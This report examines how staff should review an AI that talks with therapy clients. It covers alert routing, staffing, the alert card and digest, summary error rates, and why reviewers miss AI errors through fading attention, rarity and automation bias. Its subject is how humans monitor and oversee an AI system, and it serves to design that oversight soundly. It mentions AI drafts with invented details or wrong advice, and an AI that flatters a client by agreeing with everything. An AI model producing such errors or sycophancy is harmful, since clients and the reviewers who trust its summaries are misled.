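The best evidence on whether a fast, staffed response helps comes from remote patient monitoring, in which staff watch readings that patients send from home. Heart failure is a good test because it often worsens gradually before a patient needs hospital care. The trials below compared monitoring with usual care, except OptiLink-HF and DOT-HF, in which all patients had implants but only some had the alerts switched on. Most details come from Spethmann and colleagues and from *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring* (Assa, Vernooy and van Stipdonk, 2023).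 The first trial's death rates come from *Current Research and New Perspectives of Telemedicine in Chronic Heart Failure*.

| Trial | Who responded, and how soon | Patients | Result with monitoring and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIM-HF | Medical center, day and night | 710 | 8.4 and 8.7 deaths per 100 patient-years |
| TIM-HF2 | Medical center, day and night | 1,538, all in hospital with heart failure in the past year | 7.9 and 11.3 deaths per 100 patient-years |
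| IN-TIME | Clinics, after a central unit notified them of important changes in daily data | 664 | 3.0 and 8.2 percent died |
| OptiLink-HF | Treating physicians, within two working days | 1,002 | No significant difference in deaths or cardiovascular admissions |
| REM-HF | Hospital staff, from weekly downloads | 1,650 | 42.4 and 40.8 percent died or had a cardiovascular admission |
| DOT-HF | Physicians, after the implant alerted the patient | 335 | 60 and 36 unscheduled admissions |

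The pattern partly fits the idea that response matters. In the two trials with fewer deaths, someone was assigned to watch the data and either act on it or make sure others knew. REM-HF, where staff looked at trends once a week, found no benefit. In OptiLink-HF, doctors responded inappropriately to 40 percent of alerts. Some never contacted the patient, some called too late, especially over weekends and holidays, and others made contact but didn't give appropriate treatment.

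A later analysis of OptiLink-HF suggested that patients did better when doctors handled the alerts properly. This is weak evidence for responding promptly, because clinics that answer alerts on time probably look after their patients better in other ways too.

TIM-HF, the clearest counterexample, had the same kind of round-the-clock center as TIM-HF2 but made no difference to deaths. TIM-HF2 chose its patients based on the first trial, recruiting people who had recently been in hospital. This probably explains much of the difference, because staff can prevent deterioration only in patients who are about to deteriorate. IN-TIME's patients may also explain some of its success. According to *Implant-based multi-parameter telemonitoring of patients with heart failure and a defibrillator*, deaths in the trial were more common than in similar studies, particularly in the group without monitoring.

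DOT-HF shows that acting on a poor alert can make things worse. It used an alert, based on fluid in the lungs, that preceded only about 21 percent of heart failure admissions in another study. Patients with the alert made 250 unscheduled outpatient visits, compared with 84 in the group without it, and the extra visits may have led doctors to admit people who would have recovered at home.

Pooling more trials doesn't settle the matter. *Digital Health Strategies in Heart Failure* (Surducan, Margan and colleagues, 2026) found 21 percent fewer deaths in programs with a dedicated team and set thresholds for action. Programs where clinicians looked at the data only intermittently had 7 percent fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. However, it is unclear which trials belong in which group, because the paper describes BEAT-HF, a trial that found no benefit, as low-intensity monitoring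 but leaves it out of the list of low-intensity trials.

Kwaah, Olumuyide and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, reviewed 32 trials and found no program feature reliably linked to results. Two of five trials with proactive clinicians reduced heart failure readmissions, compared with three of 16 in which clinicians only reacted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ferreira and Muller (2026), in *Remote Patient Monitoring in Heart Failure*, pooled deaths from 41 trials and found about 9 percent fewer with monitoring. Telephone support, home readings and implants did about equally well. The review grouped the trials by technology, so readers can learn little from the result about how quickly anyone responded.

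It is also unclear whether a program needs staff overnight. *Effects of Home Telemonitoring Interventions on Patients With Chronic Heart Failure* cites a review of patients with stable disease in which support at all hours reduced heart failure admissions by an estimated 36 percent, compared with 30 percent for support during office hours. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

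Together, the trials suggest that a prompt response is often necessary but not enough. The alert also has to be accurate, the client has to be at real risk, and the person who answers needs something useful to do. A heart nurse who sees a patient's weight rising can arrange a change of medication that day. A reviewer who phones a suicidal client has no equally simple remedy, so we can't use these results to predict how many clients a prompt phone call would help.

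### The treating professional or a shared team

The treating professional is likely to know what an odd remark means, what the client has tried before and whether his sister has a key to his flat. But a therapist who works 40 hours a week and spends 25 of them in sessions is free to open an alert in only 15 of the week's 168 hours, or 9 percent, so she can't be the only recipient of an Immediate alert.

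A shared team has the opposite strengths. At Cerebral, crisis specialists usually triaged an alert within a minute of it appearing, which a therapist checking alerts between sessions could not do. *Outsourcing the Remote Management of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* describes a hospital that had processed only a third of its implant transmissions within a week. After an external center took over, it reviewed every transmission within two working days and promptly told the hospital about anything important. The hospital previously had no set procedure for this work, so some of the improvement may have come from introducing one.

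In a simple queue calculation, alerts also wait less time when reviewers work as a team. If two reviewers each receive five alerts an hour in separate queues, the mean wait is 50 minutes. Sharing one queue of ten alerts an hour cuts this to about 23 minutes, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog.

Clinicians who do this work still want someone on the patient's own care team to see the alerts. Ware, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *User-Centered Adaptation of an Existing Heart Failure Telemonitoring Program*, interviewed 23 patients and eight clinicians at a Toronto clinic where patients enter their weight, blood pressure and symptoms in an app called Medly each morning. Nurse practitioners handled alerts on weekdays, and each patient's cardiologist took the more critical ones. Most interviewees thought the program would work best if the person answering was involved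 in the patient's care. One patient said that in an earlier program, his doctor had been fourth or fifth in line to see his readings.

To save money, the clinic replaced the nurse practitioners on this task with an in-house registered nurse, who passed harder cases to the cardiologists. This is a useful compromise because a nurse on the same team can read the record and consult a doctor in the clinic. The interviews can't show whether patients did better as a result.

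A therapy practice can send Immediate and Urgent alerts to the shared team and the rest to the treating professional, who also gets a copy of everything the team handled. The team doesn't know each client as the therapist does, so each client's file needs a short note that the therapist keeps current. It should list the safety plan, prescriptions, emergency contacts and any phrases with a special meaning for that client, such as "red" for being about to act.

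The team can also keep some continuity by sending related alerts to the same reviewer. *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring* (Sane, Jäntti and colleagues, 2025) describes a large heart clinic in Helsinki where the specialist who judged an unclear alert also judged the follow-up reading one to three months later. A client's second alert within a week should go to the reviewer who took the first one, if she is on duty.

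Some designs rely on the client to pass the alert on, for example by having the AI suggest that he call his therapist. The EVOLVO trial tested something similar with 200 heart patients. In one group, implants sent alerts to a website that staff checked at least once a day. In the other, the implant beeped and the patient had to contact the clinic. Assa and colleagues report that staff reviewed the data after 1.4 days in the website group and 24.8 days in the beep group. The website group also had fewer emergency and urgent clinic visits, 75 against 117. It is still worth having the AI suggest the call, but that can't replace an alert to staff.

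### Nights, weekends and leave

Heart implant clinics mostly don't answer alerts at night. Varma (2023), in *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management*, says clinics should respond to the most serious alerts within one business day and should tell patients that monitoring isn't an emergency service. Under that limit, even a serious alert that arrives on Friday evening could wait until Monday.

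A therapy practice can't simply copy this limit, because an implanted defibrillator treats a lethal heart rhythm by itself within seconds, and the clinic reads about it later. The nearest equivalent is the AI's crisis message, which is far weaker because the client has to read it and decide to call.

Response times can lengthen when a service moves from a trial to routine care, as they did in German heart failure telemonitoring. Regulators approved telemonitoring partly because of the TIM-HF2 trial, whose center operated day and night. The rules for routine care require centers to review most patients' data only five days a week. A center has 24 hours to process an alert and up to 48 to tell the patient's own doctor that action is needed. Spethmann and colleagues report that a study of telemonitoring in routine care was to begin in 2025. Until its results are available, nobody can assume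 that the slower service saves as many lives. A practice that tests its alerts with a team on call should likewise expect different results if it later drops the night shift.

In Toronto, cardiologists volunteered to cover the weekends. One clinician said it was unfair to keep one person on call all the time, and another was content to go camping out of reach because the app instructs patients automatically. One patient was delighted when her cardiologist called at seven on a Sunday morning about a slightly high reading. Goodwill like this is a poor basis for a safety system because it can run out without anyone noticing.

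Therapists in small practices could share a paid rota with other practices or hire an outside crisis team. If they can do neither, the AI shouldn't hold open-ended conversations about distress at hours when nobody can respond, and clients should know which hours those are. But if the AI is switched off at night, some clients will turn to a general chatbot, where their therapist can't see the conversations.

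Alerts at the two lower levels go to the treating professional, so someone else has to cover them when she is on leave. Her calendar can redirect them automatically to a colleague from her last working day, so she doesn't have to remember to arrange cover. The colleague needs access to the client notes before the leave starts. When she returns, she should get a list of her colleague's decisions, including the alerts he judged harmless, because she may read them differently.

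### How many people it takes

According to Varma's summary of the consensus, clinics need at least 3.0 full-time staff per 1,000 patients with monitored implants. That number is based mostly on experience, and actual staffing varies widely. In *Strategies to enhance remote monitoring adherence*, clinics for American veterans that did well at keeping patients connected had 5.5 staff per 1,000 patients, and those that did worst had 1.9. *Evaluation of a Heart Failure Telemonitoring Program Through a Microsimulation Model*, a cost model of Medly, assumes that one nurse can manage 500 patients (two nurses per 1,000) because the software sends patients routine advice.

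The Helsinki clinic managed with fewer staff, about 1.1 per 1,000 implants. On a typical working day, three and a half nurses and half a doctor looked after 3,732 implants. The implants sent 2,306 alerts in 2023, or 0.62 per patient, and staff read each one on the same business day. About 13 percent of the alerts led to a clinic visit or advice to go to an emergency department. Nurses evaluated about half of the alerts and asked a doctor about a quarter of those. In April, however, the clinic had to postpone its routine checks because it was short of staff.

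The number of alerts depends heavily on where a program sets its thresholds. In *Feasibility of weekly patient-reported symptom monitoring using patients' own smartphones*, 28 people having chemotherapy filled in a symptom questionnaire each week. Numbness and tingling crossed the alert threshold in 24 percent of completed questionnaires. At that rate, 1,000 patients who all replied would trigger 240 alerts a week for this symptom alone, compared with about 12 a week for 1,000 implants in Helsinki.

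In PRO B, a German trial of symptom alerts in advanced breast cancer, staff were to phone the patient within 48 hours of an alert. According to *Providers' perspectives on implementing alert-based patient-reported outcome monitoring*, the trial's 924 patients were spread over 52 centers, and only some patients had alerts. A 48-hour limit is harder to keep when staff monitor more patients.

The therapist with 30 clients and two alerts a week receives about 3.5 alerts per client a year, which is a starting point for estimating the workload from AI conversations. At ten minutes per alert, 1,000 clients would need about 580 hours of work a year, roughly a third of one full-time post. Helsinki's experience suggests that this is too low. Its nurses each handled about nine transmissions per working day, or one every 48 minutes, because they also wrote up records, phoned patients and did the program's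 other work. At that pace, 1,000 therapy clients would need about 1.6 full-time staff.

Covering the night raises the minimum further. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes about five full-time people, however few alerts arrive. If the reviewer on duty could handle four alerts an hour, the team could serve about 340 therapists with 10,000 clients in total. A practice with ten therapists would send about 20 alerts a week, leaving the reviewer on duty idle most of the time.

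Someone on call at home could cover those ten therapists more cheaply. But if alerts came evenly over 24 hours, about one a night would arrive between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., and nearly half of them would be false. The person on call would soon be tired, so the practice would do better to share night cover with several other practices.

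## What the reviewer should see

Reviewers are unlikely to start with the full transcripts, so the practice has to decide what a shorter version contains and how reviewers can check it. An on-call reviewer woken by an alert may never have met the client, and has one screen and a few minutes to decide whether to phone. The client's own therapist, preparing for an appointment, has more time and knows the history, but has several conversations to catch up on.

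### The screen Google built for g-AMIE

The best-documented screen for this kind of review belongs to g-AMIE, which takes a patient's history but leaves the advice to a physician. Vedadi and colleagues published its design in July 2025, after developing it with ten outpatient physicians. Each physician spent an hour on a video call, answering questions and then sketching an ideal screen. All ten wanted a SOAP note, the format doctors already use to hand over patients. Its four parts are what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). The physicians also wanted to see the whole conversation and edit the note.

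The finished screen has the patient's complaint at the top, the full transcript on the left and the editable note in the middle. On the right, the physician can either send the AI's draft message, with or without changes, or request a follow-up consultation.

Several AI agents produce this material. One talks with the patient, while another checks each reply for individualized advice and rewrites it up to three times before the patient sees it. After the chat, a third agent drafts the subjective and objective parts of the note, uses them to write the assessment and plan, and then writes the patient message. A mistake in the early parts can therefore carry over into the later ones. In one case, the agent left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of the note, and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely.

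The team tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had instructions not to give individual advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed each case on the screen without knowing who had taken the history, and independent physicians rated the results.

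| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual advice before approval | 90% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Patient messages accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Scenarios in which edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 80% | 83.3% |

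Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 60 percent as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, though comparing across two studies is rough. That would be far too slow for a therapist with 90 conversations a week. Reviews of g-AMIE took slightly longer than reviews of the human clinicians, probably because its notes were much longer.

### What the physicians' edits added

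A physician could change anything in g-AMIE's draft before the patient saw it. These edits improved diagnostic quality in four of the 60 scenarios, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20. The harm could therefore be partly due to chance, but the trial provides no evidence that the edits improved diagnoses overall.

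Edits to the human clinicians' notes helped more, improving diagnostic quality in 17 to 20 percent of scenarios. g-AMIE's notes were already better, so they had less to correct and more that an edit could make worse. The reviewing physicians also had no information about the patient that g-AMIE lacked.

Physicians' acceptance of a message was a poor guide to its quality. They accepted g-AMIE's message in 56 of 60 scenarios, but the independent raters thought 26 of the 60 messages lacked appropriate edits. Since physicians rejected only four messages, they accepted at least 22 that a rater would have edited differently.

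The physicians' edits had some value that the diagnostic ratings did not reflect. Vedadi and colleagues report that the physicians consistently corrected invented details and often added tests or advice to seek more urgent care. The physicians had no training in the task, and some edited with billing or other clinicians in mind, so practice might improve the results.

Editing therefore seems to be a better safeguard against wrong facts than against wrong judgments. A reviewer can check the transcript to see whether the patient mentioned abdominal pain, but if she disagrees with the draft about what the pain means, she may be wrong. A therapist is better placed than these physicians when she knows something the AI doesn't, such as why she set a client's exposure exercises. Before she releases an answer, the screen could prompt her to check whether the facts match the transcript and whether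 anything else she knows about the client changes the advice. This only helps if she reads the draft critically, which reviewers often fail to do.

Seven of the reviewing physicians also described the work in interviews. They found editing mentally demanding, disliked the large block of text in the subjective section and asked for bullet points. They said two options were too few and wanted to be able to phone the patient, order tests or call an ambulance from the same screen. A reviewer handling a crisis alert needs these actions even more.

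### Therapists and AI summaries

A therapist preparing for a session has a different task. *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (Wang, Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) examines this task using TheraTrack, a dashboard in which a language model summarizes the diaries, thought records and other homework that clients do between sessions. The team surveyed 27 licensed therapists, then watched 14 use the dashboard for 15 to 20 minutes with a simulated client and interviewed them.

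Eleven of the 14 therapists strongly agreed that the summaries reduced their workload. Several still compared the summary with their own reading of the homework. One wanted to be sure she had not missed anything. Another checked which patterns matched what the client had told her and which didn't, without assuming the summary was wrong where they differed. This is a good habit, although it uses some of the time the summary saves. It also requires the therapist to have formed her own view from something other than the summary.

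What a therapist sees first can affect how she reads the rest. One participant looked at the charts before the summary and said they helped "shape the lens" through which she read it. If the chart showed less sleep than usual, she searched the summary for reasons. That works well when the chart is right. Brodeur and colleagues report that the physicians who supervised AMIE in Boston warned of a related problem, diagnostic anchoring, in which a clinician holds on to the first explanation offered. Clinicians at the same clinic said AMIE's summaries had shifted their visits from gathering information to verifying it, so a wrong summary could narrow what they asked about.

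In the survey, ten of the 27 therapists wanted to track changes in the client's condition, and ten wanted to see the client's own insights. Only five chose completion rates, and four chose time spent on exercises. One therapist said that months of stagnation can pass unnoticed when nobody puts the information together.

Other dashboards combine summaries and original material in different ways. MindfulDiary (2024), an early design that Wang and colleagues cite, prompts people to write daily reflections and highlights recurring themes. Themes alone wouldn't help much with the client who is slowly withdrawing, since poor sleep would be a theme in both March and April. *RECOVER* (2025) describes a dashboard for an AI that talks with cancer patients after surgery. It lists patients by the severity the model assigned, shows answers to key questions in the middle, and puts the raw conversation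 below each summary.

In *MIND* (2026), 16 mental health clinicians preferred a dashboard that presented the client's information as a story over one that only listed facts. Five started with the session recap and the timeline. One found transcripts too wordy for daily practice, and two complained about too much clicking. These preferences are useful for layout, but they don't show whether clinicians would notice if the story were wrong.

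### How often summaries are wrong

The closest evidence on errors comes from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, to rate drafts from their own visits in summer 2024. Of 356 drafts, 18 percent left out something the physician would have included and 11.5 percent contained something invented. About 5 percent had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a discussion of weight loss and fatigue.

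These physicians had been in the room and usually rated the draft within hours. They could notice that the weight loss was missing because they remembered the patient mentioning it. A therapist who reads a summary of a client's conversation with an AI has no such memory, so she can find an omission only by reading the transcript.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3 percent of the 565 resulting notes. Two of the scribes documented physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Another note recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly taken it back. The equivalent for a therapy client would be a summary that recorded a phone call to her sister when she had written that she meant to call but didn't.

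| Study | Material | Omissions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes, rated by the physicians who saw the patients | 18% of notes | 11.5% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from three scribes | 15.4% of notes | Not given as a single rate |
| Asgari and colleagues (2025) | 12,999 note sentences, checked by 50 doctors | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |

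The figures from Asgari's team, which Fox and colleagues cite, look much lower because they are rates per sentence. If 1.47 percent of sentences contain an invention and the errors are independent, a ten-sentence summary has a 14 percent chance of containing at least one. A therapist who reads 30 such summaries a week would see about four that contain an invention.

Error rates also depend on what the checker counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer the same suspected errors, it confirmed 9.3 percent under strict instructions and 79 percent under lenient ones. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 35.2 percent in notes from 100 consultations when every reasonable clinical inference counted as a hallucination. When such inferences were allowed, the rate fell to 9.1 percent, close to the human annotators' 10.4 percent. A practice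 that asks a vendor for its error rate should also ask what instructions the checker followed.

The distinction between fact and inference matters to a therapist. "She skipped choir practice" is what the client reported, while "she is withdrawing from other people" is an interpretation, even if it is probably right. A summary can include both if it labels the interpretation as such and shows the messages it is based on.

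Omissions are harder to deal with because the reader sees nothing wrong. A second AI may not help if the practice only asks it whether the summary is complete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI checkers are good at verifying what a note contains but poor at noticing what it lacks. They did better when they had to decide separately whether each fact from the conversation appeared in the note.

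But somebody still has to decide which facts matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions from AI summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of them meaningful, but both did for only 71. A therapist can avoid part of this problem by writing a short list of standing questions for each client. For the client who skipped choir practice, the list might cover sleep, activities, contact with her sister and any thoughts of suicide. Each week's digest then includes an answer to every question, even if the answer is "not mentioned", so the therapist will see if she has stopped writing about choir.

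Notes can also be too short. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, psychologists rated AI notes lower for succinctness than physicians did, perhaps because concise notes leave out the client's circumstances and story. The sample was small, but this explanation is plausible enough to justify keeping a few of the client's own sentences.

### Links back to the transcript

Links from a summary to its source make errors easier to find. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) gave 20 people medical notes with AI summaries and asked them questions about the contents. With the links, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. Where the summary was wrong, people answered 12.5 percent of questions correctly without the links and 70 percent with them. Where it was accurate, they answered 75 percent correctly without the links and 90 percent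 with them, a difference that could have been chance.

Most of the readers were laypeople, and they could use the questions to find the faulty passages. A busy therapist would have no such question to alert her to a problem, so the benefit would probably be smaller. Of the 159 links, 12 were incorrect and another 18 slightly distorted the meaning.

A summary saves the reviewer no time if they check every link. Medical experts took 10 to 25 minutes to validate one summary of about 150 words and its links against a source of about 300 words, which takes little more than a minute to read. It makes sense to check only the links for the two or three statements that would change what the therapist does.

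They can also reassure people who never open them. Because the raw data was attached, some TheraTrack users found it hard to imagine that the summary could contain made-up details. Kambhamettu and colleagues included another feature worth copying. The reader can hold down a key to highlight every passage in the source that the summary used, which leaves what it omitted unhighlighted.

### The alert card

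Suppose the client who has been sleeping badly and has stopped answering her sister's calls writes to the AI late on Tuesday, April 7. She mentions a suicidal thought for the first time but states no plan or intention, so the alert is Urgent and the reviewer on duty has an hour. The card might look like this.

| Part of the card | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Reason and deadline | Urgent: new suicidal thought, no stated plan or intention. Received 10:41 p.m., response due by 11:41 p.m. |
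| Client's own words | "Some nights I think it would be easier for everyone if I wasn't here." |
| Surrounding messages | Just before, she wrote that her sister had called again and she had let it ring. Afterwards she wrote "not like that, I'm just tired" and closed the app at 10:43. |
| The AI's reply | The pre-approved crisis message, in full. It asked whether she was thinking of ending her life. |
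| What the client was told | The app showed her the crisis line and told her that someone from the practice would phone by 11:41. |
| Past alerts | None about suicide. Digest items on poor sleep (March 3) and skipped choir practice (March 17). |
| Therapist's note | Lives alone. Emergency contact is her sister. Link to safety plan. No phrases with a special meaning. |
| Actions | Take charge of the alert, phone the client, phone her emergency contact, call emergency services, send a pre-approved message, hand over to the backup, or close the alert with a reason |

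The card should show the client's own words first because a paraphrase could easily change their meaning. "Suicidal ideation" sounds more definite than what she wrote, and "feeling like a burden" sounds less serious. The card should also include the surrounding messages, usually two or three on each side, and link to the full transcript. For example, "Not like that" makes immediate danger less likely, but she may have written it to end the conversation, so the reviewer should still phone her. The card should update if she writes again.

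The card shows the AI's reply because the reviewer may have to correct it. She also needs to know what the practice has promised the client. If the client expects a call by 11:41 and none comes, the client may conclude that nobody read her message.

The therapist's note covers what a short extract can't, such as a private code that the client explained weeks earlier.

The card lists more actions than g-AMIE's two because the reviewer may need to do several things in quick succession. For the client who asks about stopping her exposure exercises, the card would need different ones, such as approving the AI's draft answer, rewriting it, or saving the question for the next session.

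### The digest before the appointment

The same client's appointment is on Thursday, April 9, a week after the last one. Each date in parentheses below stands for a link to the message.

| Part of the digest | What the therapist sees |
|---|---|
| Alerts and what happened | One Urgent alert (April 7). The reviewer phoned at 10:58 p.m. Link to the reviewer's record. |
| Changes since last time | Sister: answered one call the week before, none this week (April 5, April 7). Sleep: "five hours or so" (March 31), now "three hours, maybe" (April 7). Choir: not mentioned since March 17. |
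| Possible pattern, inferred by the AI | Less contact with other people since early March (March 17, April 5, April 7) |
| Topics | Her sister, a deadline at work, what to cook |
| In her words | "I keep meaning to call her back and then it's midnight." (April 5) |
| Unanswered questions | Could her sister come to a session? The AI said it would pass this on for Thursday. (April 3) |
| AI replies to check | Suggested that she tell her sister she needs some distance (April 5) |

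The last row may be the most useful for Thursday. The AI's suggestion could deepen the change that worries the therapist, and a digest of only the client's side would omit that suggestion.

The system should keep the earlier answers to the standing questions and show the old and new statements together, as it does here for sleep. If it showed only "Sleep has worsened," the therapist would have to trust a comparison she can't see.

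A therapist can read a 200-word digest in about 50 seconds, so digests for 30 clients would take 25 minutes a week. Opening three links per client and reading 100 words at each would add nearly 40 minutes. The total is a little over an hour, compared with 9.4 hours for the full conversations. The digest doesn't help if she never gets the chance to open it, as happened to some clinicians in Boston, so it should appear in the appointment entry in her calendar or record system.

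The digest also shouldn't determine what the session covers. One therapist in the TheraTrack study pointed out that a client may arrive wanting to talk about something that happened just beforehand, so this client may not want to begin with her sister.

### What to leave out

Both displays should omit the AI's long explanations of its reasoning, which g-AMIE's reviewers often deleted. They can also omit completion counts, unless the therapist has asked for them. The night reviewer doesn't need to see the client's February discussion of her marriage, which she may not have agreed to share with a team.

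Neither display should show a risk score on its own. A reviewer who sees 0.80 will probably read it as an 80 percent chance of a crisis, but if scores are as inflated as Cerebral's were in October, the actual chance would be roughly even. The score also doesn't distinguish a client who has named a method from one who has quoted a bleak song lyric, though the reviewer would respond to them very differently. The system can use scores to decide which alerts to raise, while the card shows the reviewer the words that triggered each alert.

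A sentiment chart plots how positive or negative a client's messages sound, but averaging can also hide the message that matters. Suppose a client sends ten messages this week, each scored from −1 to 1. Nine are about dinner and work and score 0.4 each, and one is about not wanting to be here and scores −0.9. The average is 0.27. If last week's average was 0.20, the chart shows an improvement.

Sentiment can also move in the opposite direction from the client's progress. A client who is doing her exposure exercises may sound more anxious than one who has quietly stopped, and a client may sound happier because the AI agrees with everything she says. If the therapist wants a chart, a questionnaire the client fills in regularly is a better basis, because the therapist can look up the answer behind every point.

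## How often reviewers miss errors

A reviewer can miss an important problem even when it is on her screen. Her attention may fade during a long session, or she may stop looking closely because problems are so rare. She may also show automation bias, accepting the AI's verdict without forming her own. Psychologists have studied these causes separately, mostly in people who watched or searched displays. A practice needs to know which cause it faces, because a rest break may restore attention but won't make a wrong draft less convincing.

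### Fading attention

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long airborne radar operators could keep watch. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes his test. People watched a pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second, and had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes. They missed far more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. People who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely.

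The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy had fallen by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly. In later experiments with other tasks, at least half of the total loss came within the first 15 minutes.

People may still see the signals as well as before but become less willing to report doubtful ones. This is suggested by the fact that those who report fewer real signals also tend to raise fewer false alarms. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, adds that some people may simply stop watching for a while. Researchers still disagree about how much each explanation contributes. An "unsure" button might help a tired reviewer who hesitates over a doubtful remark, and so might a well-timed reminder. Shalev reports that performance rose sharply when a phone message an hour into Mackworth's test encouraged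 people to try harder, but warning them in advance to be on high alert at certain moments had no effect.

These experiments mostly used clocks, lights and tones, and the signals soon vanished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A transcript does too, so Mackworth's results are a poor guide to how much a reviewer will miss when she can reread a sentence.

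### Rare problems

People miss rare things even when they have unlimited time to look. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

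Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar difference among radiologists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all mammograms showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, they missed 12 percent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening.

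The later session was obviously a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But radiologists would probably try harder with mammograms they believed came from real patients.

If 1 percent of a therapist's conversations are concerning, reading every conversation resembles the harder condition. Reading only the conversations flagged by a monitor as accurate as the one in the Ash audit resembles the easier condition, because slightly more than half of those flags are correct. A good monitor may therefore make the reviewer more observant as well as saving her time.

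*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists demonstrations of the effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage and skin lesions, all of which are visual. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) ran a test closer to reading, reported in *Hacking The Human*. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and 1, 5 or 20 percent of the emails were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. The participants were 33 students, according to the security company Kaspersky. Each student in the 1 percent group received only three attacks, so the result depends on very few events. Spotting a malicious email is also a different skill from noticing that a coach agrees too readily.

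### Trusting the automation

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to: errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem that the automated aid didn't flag, and errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. A therapist makes the first kind of error if she skips a worrying conversation because the monitor raised no alert, and the second if she releases a draft that wrongly calls a painkiller safe.

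The classic experiment put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the instruments. Aviation Today (2000) reports that the students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those without it. *Automation*, a report on this research, attributes the omissions to the presence of the aid, but adds that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly.

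*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more recent study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

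These were images too. But of the causes of missed errors, automation bias has the most evidence from text, because doctors now read a lot of material written by language models.

### Faulty drafts and faulty advice

The closest evidence on approval before delivery is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and edited them before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, and on average the physicians left the error uncorrected in two thirds of those drafts.

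Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft had a typo in a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, and only one corrected all four.

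At least 65 percent of the physicians missed each error, but only 35 to 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited. So at least 20 percent edited the draft but left the error in. A practice that treats edits as proof of careful reading would wrongly conclude that those physicians had read the draft carefully.

More than one draft in five was faulty and there were only 18 messages, so the rarity of errors and fading attention can't explain much of this. Nine out of ten physicians called the drafts trustworthy, which fits automation bias. But no comparison group wrote replies without AI, so some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway.

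Doctors can also abandon a right answer after seeing a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. In 48 cases the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of these (35 percent) the physician gave up the right answer.

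Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI, but in only two of 25 where they didn't. The team did not assign convincing sources at random, so physicians who already doubted their answers may have been readier to see support. Still, links in a therapist's digest could lead her to accept a wrong statement if she glances at a linked message and it seems to fit.

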